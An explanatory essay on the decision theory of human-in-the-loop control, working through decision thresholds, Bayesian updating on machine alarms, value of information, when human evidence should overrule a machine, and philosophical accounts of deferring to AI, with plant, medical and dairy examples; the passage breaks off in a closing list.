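# When a machine's recommendation should change a human decision: the decision theory of human-in-the-loop control

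## What does it take for a recommendation to change a decision?

In human-in-the-loop control, a machine gives an alarm, a forecast or a recommendation, and a person, who can overrule it, makes or approves the final decision. Examples include an air traffic controller who receives a collision warning, a doctor whose software flags a suspicious scan, and a judge who reads a computed risk score before setting bail. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a standard for when the machine's output should change what the person does and a way to calculate what that output is worth.

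In decision theory, *states* are the ways the world might be, such as a pump being faulty or healthy. *Actions* are the things the person can do. Each pairing of an action with a state has a *utility*, a number for how good the result would be. The person does not know the state but can give each state a probability, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility.

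*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians from National Academies Press, describes a man with chronic pancreatitis whose internists wanted him to have an operation. The surgeons were reluctant because about 5% of patients die in it. The man had a life expectancy of 20 years and told his doctors that 20 years in pain were worth 12 years without pain. Surgery relieves the pain in about 60% of cases, so survivors can expect the equivalent of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12 = 16.8 pain-free years. Including the operative deaths lowers the average to about 16, compared with 12 without surgery. (The primer gives 16.8 as the value of surgery, which leaves out the deaths, but surgery ranks higher either way.) The calculation persuaded the surgeons, and they scheduled the operation.

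### The cost table and the decision threshold

Suppose an operator at a chemical plant must decide once a shift whether to shut down a unit that may have a fault. The base rate, which is the probability of a fault before anyone looks at evidence about the particular case, is 2%. A needless shutdown costs 10, perhaps in thousands of dollars, a missed fault costs 190, and a correct decision costs nothing.

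| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 10 |
| Keep running | 190 | 0 |

The table lists losses, so the best action is the one with the smallest expected loss. The two non-zero cells give the losses from the two possible errors. Running a faulty unit is an *error of omission*, or miss, because the operator did not act when action was needed. Shutting down a healthy unit is an *error of commission*, or false alarm, because the operator acted when there was no need.

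Write p for the probability of a fault, F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss. Shutting down loses F whenever there is no fault, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Running loses M whenever there is one, so its expected loss is p × M. Shutting down is better when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, and rearranging gives

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting has the higher expected utility. Here it is 10 / (10 + 190), or 5%. An operator who knows only the base rate of 2% should keep running, for an expected loss of 0.02 × 190 = 3.8 per shift, compared with 9.8 for shutting down every time.

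Setting the cost of correct decisions to zero doesn't affect the choice, because only the difference within each column matters. In a real plant, a shutdown that catches a fault costs money too. If every shutdown costs 10 and a fault left running costs 200, a miss is still 190 worse than a shutdown, and the threshold is still 5%.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this reasoning to medicine in 1975, in *Therapeutic Decision Making*. According to *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, the model assumes that a patient either has one particular illness or does not, that an effective treatment exists, and that the doctor must decide while still unsure of the diagnosis. The threshold for treating is then C / (C + B), where C is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. B is also the loss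 from a miss. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues derive the threshold from the utilities of the four outcomes as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of needless treatment. With B = 190 and H = 10, this again gives 5%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a decision threshold how bad someone considers each kind of error relative to the other. Some patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, are allergic to the contrast agent that the definitive test requires. According to the National Academies Press primer, many physicians say they would give such a patient anticoagulants at a 5 to 10% chance of an embolism. This implies that they consider a missed embolism 9 to 19 times as bad as needless treatment.

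Filling in the table is harder than using it. Gouvernet and colleagues note that people struggle to judge probabilities and measure utilities, and that clinicians dislike considering money at all when choosing a treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the model's thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors use, and suspect that misuse of the model is one reason. When an illness is defined by the very outcome that treatment should prevent, the same uncertainty can be counted twice, once in the probability and again in the loss. The same mistake can happen in the plant. Suppose that the fault is a cracked bearing, that half of cracked bearings break, and that a breakdown costs 380. A missed crack then costs 190 on average, which the operator should multiply by the 2% chance of a crack. Multiplying it by the 1% chance of a breakdown would halve the risk twice, because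 both the 190 and the 1% already account for the cracked bearings that don't break.

Another possible reason is that the table used the company's values, not the operator's. An operator who minds a needless shutdown twice as much as the company does has a threshold of 20/210, or 9.5%, so waiting for stronger evidence is not a mistake.

### What an alarm does to the probability

The plant also has an automatic alarm. Its *hit rate*, the share of real faults that set it off, is 90%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of fault-free shifts on which it goes off, is 5%. The operator wants a different figure, the probability of a fault given that the alarm has sounded.

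Out of 10,000 shifts, 200 have a fault, and the alarm sounds on 180 of them. Of the 9,800 shifts without a fault, it sounds on 490. That makes 670 alarms, 180 of them real, so an alarm raises the probability of a fault from 2% to about 27%. The alarm stays silent on the other 9,330 shifts, of which 20 have a fault, so silence lowers the probability to about 0.2%.

Bayes' rule, the law of probability that governs such updates, does the same work in one line if probabilities are written as odds (the chance that something is so, divided by the chance that it is not):

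odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For an alarm, it is 90/5, or 18. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. An alarm multiplies those odds by 18, making them 18 to 49, which is a probability of 18/67, or 27%. When there is no alarm, the ratio is 10/95, a little over a tenth.

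The operator should shut down on every alarm, even though nearly three in four are false. When an alarm has a 27% chance of being real, the expected loss is 7.3 from shutting down and 51 from running on. The right choice depends on whether that probability is above or below 5%. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and action, which a person either takes or does not.

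The same comparison applies to machines that report a probability directly. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* derives the same cutoff for medical risk models, assuming the model is *calibrated*, which means that about 70% of the patients it puts at 70% turn out to have the disease. If the model isn't calibrated, a reported 27% is only a score, and comparing it with a 5% threshold means little.

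A hit rate may also depend on how advanced the problem is. The National Academies Press primer warns that a test may be less sensitive to early disease than to advanced disease, so one hit rate may not apply to all patients. If the plant's engineers measured their 90% on badly worn parts and the alarm catches only 40% of early faults, its likelihood ratio for early faults falls to 8. In a unit that develops only early faults, an alarm would then mean a 14% chance of a fault. That is still above the threshold, so the operator's best response to each signal stays the same, but the alarm would miss 60% of faults instead of 10%.

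### Two meanings of omission and commission

A false alarm becomes an error of commission only when the operator shuts the unit down. In the cost table, both kinds of error are errors in the final decision, whatever led to them.

Researchers who study automation use the same words more narrowly. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on how people use computerised aids, Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or even though other information contradicts it. These definitions cover only mistakes that the aid helped to cause, which are the mistakes that experiments on "automation bias" are designed to count. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of such experiments, concluded that imperfect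 aids lead people to make both kinds of error.

The same event can be an omission under the cost table and a commission error under Skitka's definition. Suppose the machine recommends continuing operation, the gauges point to a fault, and the operator follows the recommendation. This is an omission in the cost table because the operator did not act when action was needed. Skitka's definition classes it as a commission error because the operator followed a directive despite other evidence against it.

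### What the alarm is worth

With the alarm, the operator's best policy is to shut down when it sounds and run otherwise. This policy still leads to losses in two cases. On 0.2% of shifts there is a fault but no alarm, which adds 0.002 × 190 = 0.38 to the average loss per shift. On 4.9% there is an alarm but no fault, which adds 0.049 × 10 = 0.49. The total is 0.87 per shift, compared with 3.8 without the alarm.

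The difference, 2.93, is the alarm's *value of information*, the gain in expected utility from seeing a signal before deciding, if the person uses it as well as possible. For any signal, it equals the expected loss of the best action without the signal minus the average expected loss of the best action after each possible output, weighted by how often each output occurs. Real users may get less, but assuming the best possible use makes the value a property of the signal and the decision together, and keeps it from falling below zero, since a perfect user could always ignore the signal.

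The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, but the value of information also depends on their size. Multiplying both costs by ten leaves the threshold at 5% but raises the alarm's value to 29.3 per shift.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was responding to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, and Howard wanted one that also accounted for the stakes. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information by Shannon's measure, though only one matters much to the person who hears it.

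He imagined a clairvoyant who reveals the true value of an unknown for a fee. The most a person should pay for this perfect knowledge is an upper limit on what any experiment, expert or instrument could be worth. In the plant, a clairvoyant would remove the expected loss of 3.8 per shift, so no detector of this fault can be worth more than that. The existing alarm already provides about three quarters of that value.

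Information can change an action and still be worth very little. In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost (anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely) or what its lowest rival will bid (anything from 0 to 2, all equally likely). Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add 1/96 to that profit. Knowing the rival's bid would add 27/96, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. Howard's explanation was that the company can do much more with the rival's bid, because it can bid just below it, or stay out when the price is too low to be profitable. Knowing its own cost only lets the company adjust its bid between 1 and 1.5.

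### The same alarm, worth nothing

Suppose the cost of a miss falls from 190 to 20, perhaps because the company has installed a backup unit. The alarm is as accurate as before.

| | Miss costs 190 | Miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 5% | 33% |
| Probability of a fault after an alarm | 27% | 27% |
| Best action after an alarm | Shut down | Keep running |
| Expected loss with no alarm fitted | 3.80 | 0.40 |
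| Expected loss if the operator obeys every alarm | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Value of information | 2.93 | 0 |

An alarm still raises the probability to 27%, but that is now below the threshold. The operator should keep running whether or not the alarm sounds, so the alarm is worth nothing. Obeying it would be worse than having no alarm, by 0.13 a shift.

In general, a recommendation has value only if some possible output would change the choice. If one action is best after every possible output, it was also best beforehand, and the average of its expected losses after the outputs equals its expected loss before them, so the recommendation has no value. The value is above zero if some output would make a different action strictly better.

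When an operator's default is to keep running, an alarm justifies a shutdown only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the threshold odds, F/M, divided by the odds before the alarm. The alarm in this example has a likelihood ratio of 18. That is more than enough when a miss costs 190, since the required ratio is about 2.6, but too low when a miss costs 20, since the required ratio is then 24.5. How strong a recommendation must be therefore depends on the base rate and the costs, and can't be determined from the machine's specified accuracy alone.

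A machine that displays "shut down" instead of a probability has already made this comparison using its designer's costs. If the designer assumed that a miss costs 190, but the operator knows that the backup unit lowers that cost, the operator can put the chance of a fault at 27%, as the machine does, and still decide against shutting down. An operator who overrules the machine in this case is correcting the costs it used.

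The alarm's value of zero also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the operator can send a technician, at a cost of 1, to find out for certain whether there is a fault. If a miss costs 20, sending the technician every shift would be wasteful, because running on without a check has an expected loss of only 0.40. After an alarm, that expected loss rises to 5.4, and sending the technician becomes the best action. Sending the technician only after an alarm reduces the expected loss per shift to about 0.11. The alarm is therefore worth 0.29 a shift, although it was worth nothing when the operator could only shut down or run on. A warning that doesn't justify the full response may still be useful if it can trigger a cheaper one.

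Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to order a test. According to the National Academies Press primer, they should test only if the result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. For example, the exercise test for coronary artery disease detects 70% of cases and gives a false alarm in 15% of people without the disease. If a patient's chance of disease is 30%, a positive result raises it to 67%. For a man with typical angina, the chance is already about 90%. A positive result raises it to 98%, and a negative one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would begin treatment well below 76%, so they would treat him whatever the result. This is the reverse of the operator's case, where the operator would keep running anyway.

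*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives formulas for two thresholds on the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worth doing only between the two. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

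If a miss again costs 190 and consulting the alarm costs nothing, the alarm is worth consulting when the operator's prior probability of a fault is between about 0.3% and 33%. If each consultation costs 1, the range narrows to between about 0.9% and 30%. The base rate of 2% lies inside both ranges, so the alarm is worth consulting on an ordinary shift. But an operator who has heard a bearing grinding and already puts the chance of a fault at 40% should shut down even if the alarm stays silent, provided its error rates are the same on such shifts. Silence would lower the probability only to 6.6%, which is still high enough to justify a shutdown.

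## How should a person combine the machine's advice with their own evidence?

An operator who hears a bearing grinding has evidence that the alarm may lack. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying once for each:

odds after both = odds before × machine's likelihood ratio × person's likelihood ratio

This works only if the two sources are *independent given the truth*. Among faulty units, the alarm must be equally likely to sound whether or not the operator's own evidence points to a fault, and the same must hold among healthy units. The sources will still tend to agree, but only because both respond to faults.

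Suppose the operator can inspect the unit at no cost. This check finds 95% of faults and wrongly suggests a fault in 10% of healthy units. A positive check therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95/10, or 9.5, and a clear one has a ratio of 5/90, or about 0.056. The alarm's ratios are 18 when it sounds and about 0.105 when it is silent. Starting from the base rate of 2%, the probability of a fault becomes:

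| | Check positive | Check clear |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 78% | 2% |
| Alarm silent | 2% | 0.01% |

When the alarm and the check disagree, they cancel out, since 18 × 0.056 and 0.105 × 9.5 both come to about 1. The operator is back at the base rate, so the decision depends on the costs. If a miss costs 190, the threshold is 5% and the operator should keep running. If a miss costs more than 490, the threshold drops below 2%, and the same evidence justifies a shutdown.

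When the machine's advice and the person's own evidence agree, together they support a conclusion more strongly than either does alone. An alarm alone means a 27% chance of a fault and a positive check alone means 16%, but both together mean 78%. Averaging the two figures would give only 22%.

If a miss carries a loss of 190, the best policy is to shut down only if both the alarm and the check point to a fault. Compared with obeying the alarm, this lowers the expected loss per shift from 0.87 to 0.60, although it catches fewer faults (85.5% instead of 90%). The loss falls because needless shutdowns drop from 4.9% of shifts to 0.5%. If the loss from a miss is somewhat more than 490, the operator should shut down when either source points to a fault.

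Engineers use the same calculation, called the Chair–Varshney rule, to combine reports from networks of sensors. They add the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), the rule is optimal for yes/no reports that are independent given the truth and have known error rates. It can't recover the information a sensor discards when it reduces a measurement to yes or no, so an alarm that also displays its vibration reading could be more useful to the operator than one that only sounds.

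Some machines report a probability, as a human expert might. Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) sets out a theory in which the decision maker treats an expert's opinion as evidence and updates on it by Bayes' rule. A 1977 sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments*, proves that under its assumptions the decision maker should multiply their own probabilities by those of a calibrated expert and rescale the results to add up to one.

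That rule treats the expert's probabilities as new evidence, so it needs an adjustment when both parties started from the same base rate. If the plant's machine reports 27% and the operator's check alone gives 16%, each figure already includes the 2% base rate. Multiplying their odds would count the base rate twice and give less than 7%. Dividing the product by the base-rate odds of 1 to 49 gives the correct answer, 78%.

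### When to overrule the machine

The person's own evidence has to pass the same test as an alarm, except that the starting point is now the odds after the machine's output. Acting is worthwhile if

person's likelihood ratio > (F/M) / (odds after the machine's output)

With a miss at 190, F/M is 1/19. After an alarm, the odds of a fault are 18 to 49, so the operator should shut down unless their own evidence is more than about seven times as probable in a healthy unit as in a faulty one (a likelihood ratio below 0.143). If there is no alarm, the operator should shut down only if their evidence is at least 24.5 times as probable in a faulty unit as in a healthy one.

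If the machine raises an alarm but the operator's check is clear, the check is enough to overrule the alarm, because a clear result is 18 times as probable in a healthy unit as in a faulty one. If the machine raises no alarm but the check is positive, the check is not enough to overrule the machine, because a positive result is only 9.5 times as probable in a faulty unit as in a healthy one.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) analyzes a real decision of this kind at an Israeli dairy. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and triggers this alert for a tank that still holds milk. Washing that tank ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. An operator who doubts an alert can check the tank in person,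 but if it is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

True alerts are so common, at 4.8 per tank per day, that 99.975% of alerts are correct. The operators estimated that they could judge a tank's state from memory with 90% accuracy. After an alert, an operator who remembers the tank as full should still put the chance that it is empty at 99.775%. The operator should start the wash, because its expected cost is about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for going to look. Going to look would be justified only if the operator's evidence were nearly 600 times as likely with a full tank as with an empty one, and a memory that is 90% accurate makes it only 9 times as likely.

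These figures leave out the damage to an operator's reputation from ruining a tank of milk, and the effort and risk of leaving the control room. Even so, reputation would have to be worth a great deal to make up a difference that large.

### Moving one's own cut-off

Most human evidence is a matter of degree, such as how rough a bearing sounds. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, treats each piece of evidence as a reading on a scale. It assumes that readings from faulty and healthy units follow two overlapping bell curves with the same spread. The person's *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The person acts on any reading above a chosen cut-off.

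In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed that people who receive a yes/no signal from a machine use two cut-offs, a lower one after an alarm and a higher one after silence. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe this *contingent criterion* model as the usual account of how people work with such aids, though measured shifts are smaller than the ideal ones. To find the best cut-offs, as Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, explain, one takes the formula for an unaided person and replaces the base rate with the probability after the machine's output. If zero on the scale is midway between the two curves, the result is

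cut-off = ln(required likelihood ratio) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and the required ratio is the one from the override rule.

Suppose the operator judges the bearing by ear with a sensitivity of 2, so that healthy bearings average −1 on the scale and faulty ones average +1. Without an alarm system, the required ratio is 2.6 and the best cut-off is 0.47. If an alarm sounds, the required ratio falls to 0.143 and the cut-off to −0.97, so the operator should shut down unless the bearing sounds about as smooth as an average healthy one. If the alarm stays silent, the required ratio rises to 24.5 and the cut-off to 1.60, so the operator should keep running unless the bearing sounds clearly worse than an average faulty one.

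*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the joint hit rate as an average of the person's hit rates at the two cut-offs, weighted by how often the machine detects or misses a real fault. The joint false-alarm rate is the corresponding average for healthy units. In the plant, this gives:

| | Faults caught | Healthy units shut down | Expected loss per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's ear alone | 70% | 7.0% | 1.83 |
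| Alarm alone | 90% | 5.0% | 0.87 |
| Both, with two cut-offs | 91% | 2.9% | 0.64 |

The required likelihood ratio is 171 times as high when the alarm is silent as when it sounds, because the alarm's own likelihood ratio is 18 when it sounds and 0.105 when it is silent. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, point out that the ideal size of this adjustment depends only on the aid. If a miss becomes more harmful, the operator should lower both required likelihood ratios, but one should remain 171 times the other.

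In the model, an alarm is assumed to change the cut-off but not the quality of the person's evidence. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment in which the quality also seemed to change, possibly because people look more carefully after an alert. If the operator listens longer after an alarm, d′ is higher on those shifts, so each cut-off needs its own value of d′.

### When both sources make the same mistakes

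Suppose a loose mounting sometimes shakes a healthy unit, which sets off the alarm and also misleads the operator inspecting the unit. The operator's check is then positive on 50% of false alarms instead of 10%, while it still finds 95% of real faults. After an alarm, a positive check has a likelihood ratio of 95/50, or 1.9, and raises the probability of a fault from 27% to 41%. An operator who treated the alarm and the check as independent, a mistake called *correlation neglect*, would still estimate 78%. If the check only reread the alarm's own sensor, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 27%.

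The multiplication rule still works if the person's likelihood ratio is estimated from cases in which the machine gave the same output. For the plant, this means measuring how often the check is positive among true and false alarms, rather than among all faulty and healthy units. A control room could calculate these rates from its records if it logged both the check's result and the eventual diagnosis.

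*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* finds, in a model for merging probability distributions, that the result is quite sensitive to how the sources depend on each other. Dependence can also help. If the check were positive on only 2% of false alarms, because whatever sets off a false alarm is obvious to a person standing next to the unit, a positive check after an alarm would mean a 95% chance of a fault.

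### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who generally favoured statistical formulas over clinical judgement, gave the best-known example of a justified override. A formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula.

The combination rule gives the same answer. A 90% confidence that someone will go to the cinema means odds of 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is, say, a thousand times rarer among people who go to the cinema than among people who stay in, the odds fall to 9 to 1,000, a probability of less than 1%. The formula may be excellent on average and still be wrong here, because broken legs are too rare to have affected its statistics.

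A person's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what they know in a particular case. The dairy's operators put theirs at 90%, but that figure covers vague memories as well as definite ones. In one scenario that Douer and colleagues described to the staff, the shift manager had filled the tank half an hour before the alert and was out of the room when it came. A full tank lasts about four hours, so the manager's knowledge could well have met the required ratio of 600. The operator who started the wash didn't have that knowledge. The shift supervisor who rated the scenario still held the operator fully responsible, reasoning that the operator could have called the manager back.

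To use such a fact, the person must know whether the machine has already taken it into account. If the formula included the leg and still gave 90%, lowering that figure because of the leg would be a mistake. A recommendation alone doesn't show which facts it took into account. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that the algorithm instead highlight a few important features of the case and leave the decision to the person, who can combine them with private information. The proposal is theoretical and assumes that the designer and the decision maker want the same thing.

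People also differ in how well they recognise a broken leg. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of why some judges outperformed others. The researchers collected facts from case reports, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts to a machine-learning model made it better at predicting the decisions of the outperforming judges and worse at predicting those of the others. One explanation is that the better judges picked out the relevant facts more consistently, but the study covered only 62 judges.

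### When nobody knows how good the machine is

All of these calculations require the machine's error rates, which a scientist doesn't have when asking a new language model which experiments will succeed. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask whether someone in this position can use the machine's forecasts and still be sure of doing at least as well, on average, as without them.

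In one model, the person and the machine each make a noisy forecast of an unknown quantity. The person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how they vary with the machine's, which is easy to learn by asking the machine for many forecasts. The person is uncertain only about how the machine's forecasts relate to the truth, because learning that would require running experiments. They consider a range of possible relationships and look for a rule for combining the forecasts that is never worse than their own best forecast within that range, and better for some relationships in it.

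Byun and Wilder prove that such a rule exists if two conditions hold throughout the range. The covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth (how far they rise and fall together) must stay above some positive minimum, and the machine's errors must not be positively correlated with the person's. The person first uses their own forecast to work out what forecast to expect from the machine. They then adjust their forecast by a fraction of the difference between the machine's actual forecast and the expected one, using the smallest fraction that any possibility in the range would justify.

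Shared errors can reverse the direction of the right adjustment. Suppose a machine makes the same errors as the person, but twice as large. If the truth is 100 and the person forecasts 105, the machine forecasts 110. The person should then move away from the machine's forecast, from 105 down to 100. With a better machine, the person should move towards its forecast. Someone who can't tell which kind of machine they have may have no safe adjustment to make.

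Some positive correlation is tolerable. The exact condition is

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth. If a fifth of the variance in the person's forecasts is error, δ must be more than five times γ. The better the person already is, the harder this condition is to meet. In simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, the rule helped only when the person's forecasts were noisier than the machine's. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, since the machine is then mostly making up for the person's weakness. If the person knew exactly how good the machine was, almost any new information in its forecasts would help.

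The result also applies to a choice between acting and not acting, such as whether to fund an experiment. The person calculates cautious lower and upper bounds on the chance of success. They should act if the lower bound is above the threshold for acting, and not act if the upper bound is below it. Otherwise, they should make the decision they would have made alone.

To see whether real forecasts meet the conditions, Byun and Wilder compared people with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and machine errors was 0.963. For predicting the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, it was 0.216. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

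They then tried to lower the correlation by changing the models' instructions, for example by asking them to use contrarian reasoning or to predict and correct human mistakes. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task, contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments, made the correlation negative (−0.338). The model's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining its forecasts with the human forecasts cut the squared error of the best human-only prediction by about 6%, compared with 3% under the original instructions.

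## When should a person defer to the machine outright?

Weighing the machine's output against one's own evidence takes time and requires knowing how reliable both are and how their mistakes are related. An operator might prefer simply to defer to the machine, and there are two ways to do so. The operator could adopt the machine's probability, believing 27% when it reports 27%, and then choose an action using the plant's costs. Or the operator could let the machine choose, and shut down whenever it recommends a shutdown. Letting the machine choose can make sense even if the operator doesn't quite believe its probabilities.

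### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers have usually described deference as matching the expert's probabilities. If you learn that an expert gives rain a 70% chance, you should give it 70% too. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this principle, called Reflection, fails for *modest* experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to.

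Suppose the plant has two diagnostic programs, and the operator wants to defer to the better one but doesn't know which it is. Program A gives a 70% probability that it is the better program. Under Reflection, the operator should suppose that A is better and then adopt all of A's probabilities, including the 70%. But under that supposition, the probability that A is better must be 100%. So nobody can follow Reflection consistently while allowing that the expert might be modest, meaning unsure that it is the expert.

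A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. This removes the contradiction but is too permissive. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert who always gives a probability of 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true. This expert's opinions differ between the two cases, so if it learned that its opinions were the expert ones, it would know which possibility is true. Someone who is undecided between the two can therefore satisfy New Reflection, even though they would lose every time if they let this expert bet for them.

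Dorst and colleagues define deference through decisions instead. You defer to an expert if, in every possible decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities pick the action as by picking it yourself. The utilities are still yours. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on beliefs called *Total Trust*. For every quantity X and every number t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

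X can be any numerical quantity, such as the cost of running the unit until morning, and an estimate of X is its probability-weighted average. If the operator learned only that the machine's estimate of that cost was at least 50, the operator's own estimate should become at least 50, though it doesn't have to equal the machine's.

Delegation requires this condition. Suppose it fails for some uncertain payoff, so that when the machine's estimate of the payoff is at least 50, the operator's is only 40. If the choice is between that payoff and a sure payment of just under 50, the machine would take the uncertain payoff in exactly those cases. The operator would do better to take the sure payment every time.

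The condition must cover all quantities because trusting the expert about every yes/no question is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, a person assigns probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27% to three outcomes. The expert passes the corresponding test for the probability of every event. But the expert would always accept a bet that pays 29 in the first outcome and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third, and the person expects that bet to lose 0.26 on average.

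Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. (A measure is reasonable if people expect their own honest estimates to score best on it.) Doing better on one measure isn't enough, although a single score is often all that a machine's users see. Suppose, following another of the paper's examples, that a fault is present 40% of the time. Half the time a machine reports 90%, and a fault is present in 80% of those cases. The other half of the time it reports 40%, and a fault is never present. Its average squared error is 0.165, compared with 0.24 for an operator who always says 40%. But if the threshold for shutting down is 85%, the operator would do better never to shut down than to let the machine decide, because the machine would shut down whenever it reported 90%, when the chance of a fault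 is only 80%.

### An overconfident forecaster worth delegating to

Most experts deserve deference only on some subjects. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the same work, illustrates this with a weather forecaster called Alice, who gives only four different forecasts.

| Alice's chance of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 of days | Always |
| 75% | 1/3 of days | 70% |
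| 25% | 2/5 of days | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 of days | Never |

It rains on 40% of days overall. When Alice says 75%, you should believe 70% rather than match her. But on the days when she says *at least* 75%, it rains exactly 75% of the time, because the days when she is certain make up for her overconfidence on the others. Her forecasts also satisfy the condition for total trust at the other thresholds, so you can totally trust her about rain.

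Suppose that every day someone offers you a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. If you knew just the base rate, you would always refuse and gain nothing. If you let Alice decide, she accepts whenever her forecast is 75% or 100%. She loses an average of $2 on the 75% days and wins $28 on the 100% days, for an average gain of $1.20 per day overall. If you hear her forecast and know her record, you would accept only when she says 100%, and gain an average of $1.87 per day.

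Whatever the stakes, letting Alice decide is at least as good as ignoring her, and correcting her forecast yourself is at least as good as letting her decide. But if she were any more overconfident, letting her decide would be worse than ignoring her at some stakes. For example, if it rained on only 65% of the days when she forecasts a 75% chance, and the bet won $26 or lost $74, letting her decide would cost you $1.27 per day.

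For deference on a limited subject, Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust is equivalent to the accuracy condition, but they prove only one direction of its equivalence with the decision condition. They show that anyone who would let an expert make every decision that depends on the subject must totally trust the expert about it. They conjecture the converse, that anyone who totally trusts the expert about the subject would let the expert make all of those decisions.

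### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what you should do with your own reasons once an authority has given its view. Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz, argues that the authority's view should replace your own reasons, a position called *preemption*. Defenders of the *total evidence* view reply that an authority's opinion is one more piece of evidence, though often a weighty one. Lange (2025) applies this dispute to machines in *Epistemic Deference to AI*.

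The main case for preemption is the track-record argument. If the authority is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by always adopting its view, and any compromise with your own opinion risks lowering your accuracy. This is a good argument against splitting the difference or overruling the machine on a hunch, but it doesn't show that copying the machine is better than combining evidence properly. In the plant, an operator would lose 1.17 per shift by relying on the inspection alone and 0.87 by relying on the alarm alone. The track-record argument therefore implies that the operator should ignore the inspection, but using both reduces the loss to 0.60.

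Preemption and total evidence lead to the same action when your own evidence is too weak to change the decision, as the dairy operators' memories were, or when the machine already has everything you know. Preemption might work better in practice for people who can't tell strong evidence from weak, since they may do more harm by weighing their own evidence than by following the machine's recommendation.

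Critics object that an authority may not have considered everything the layperson knows. Lange thinks this problem is worse with AI, because users who see a system's strong record may assume it has already considered their reasons. A second objection is that people who let an untrustworthy authority replace their judgement can no longer find out that it is untrustworthy. A third is that they give up their own reasons and may get none in return. For example, a doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis may not know which features of the scan led to it. The last two objections would hold even if copying the machine gave the most accurate answer today, because they concern whether the person could understand that answer or notice when the machine begins to fail.

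Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a machine of proven reliability, but to withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the machine has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees.
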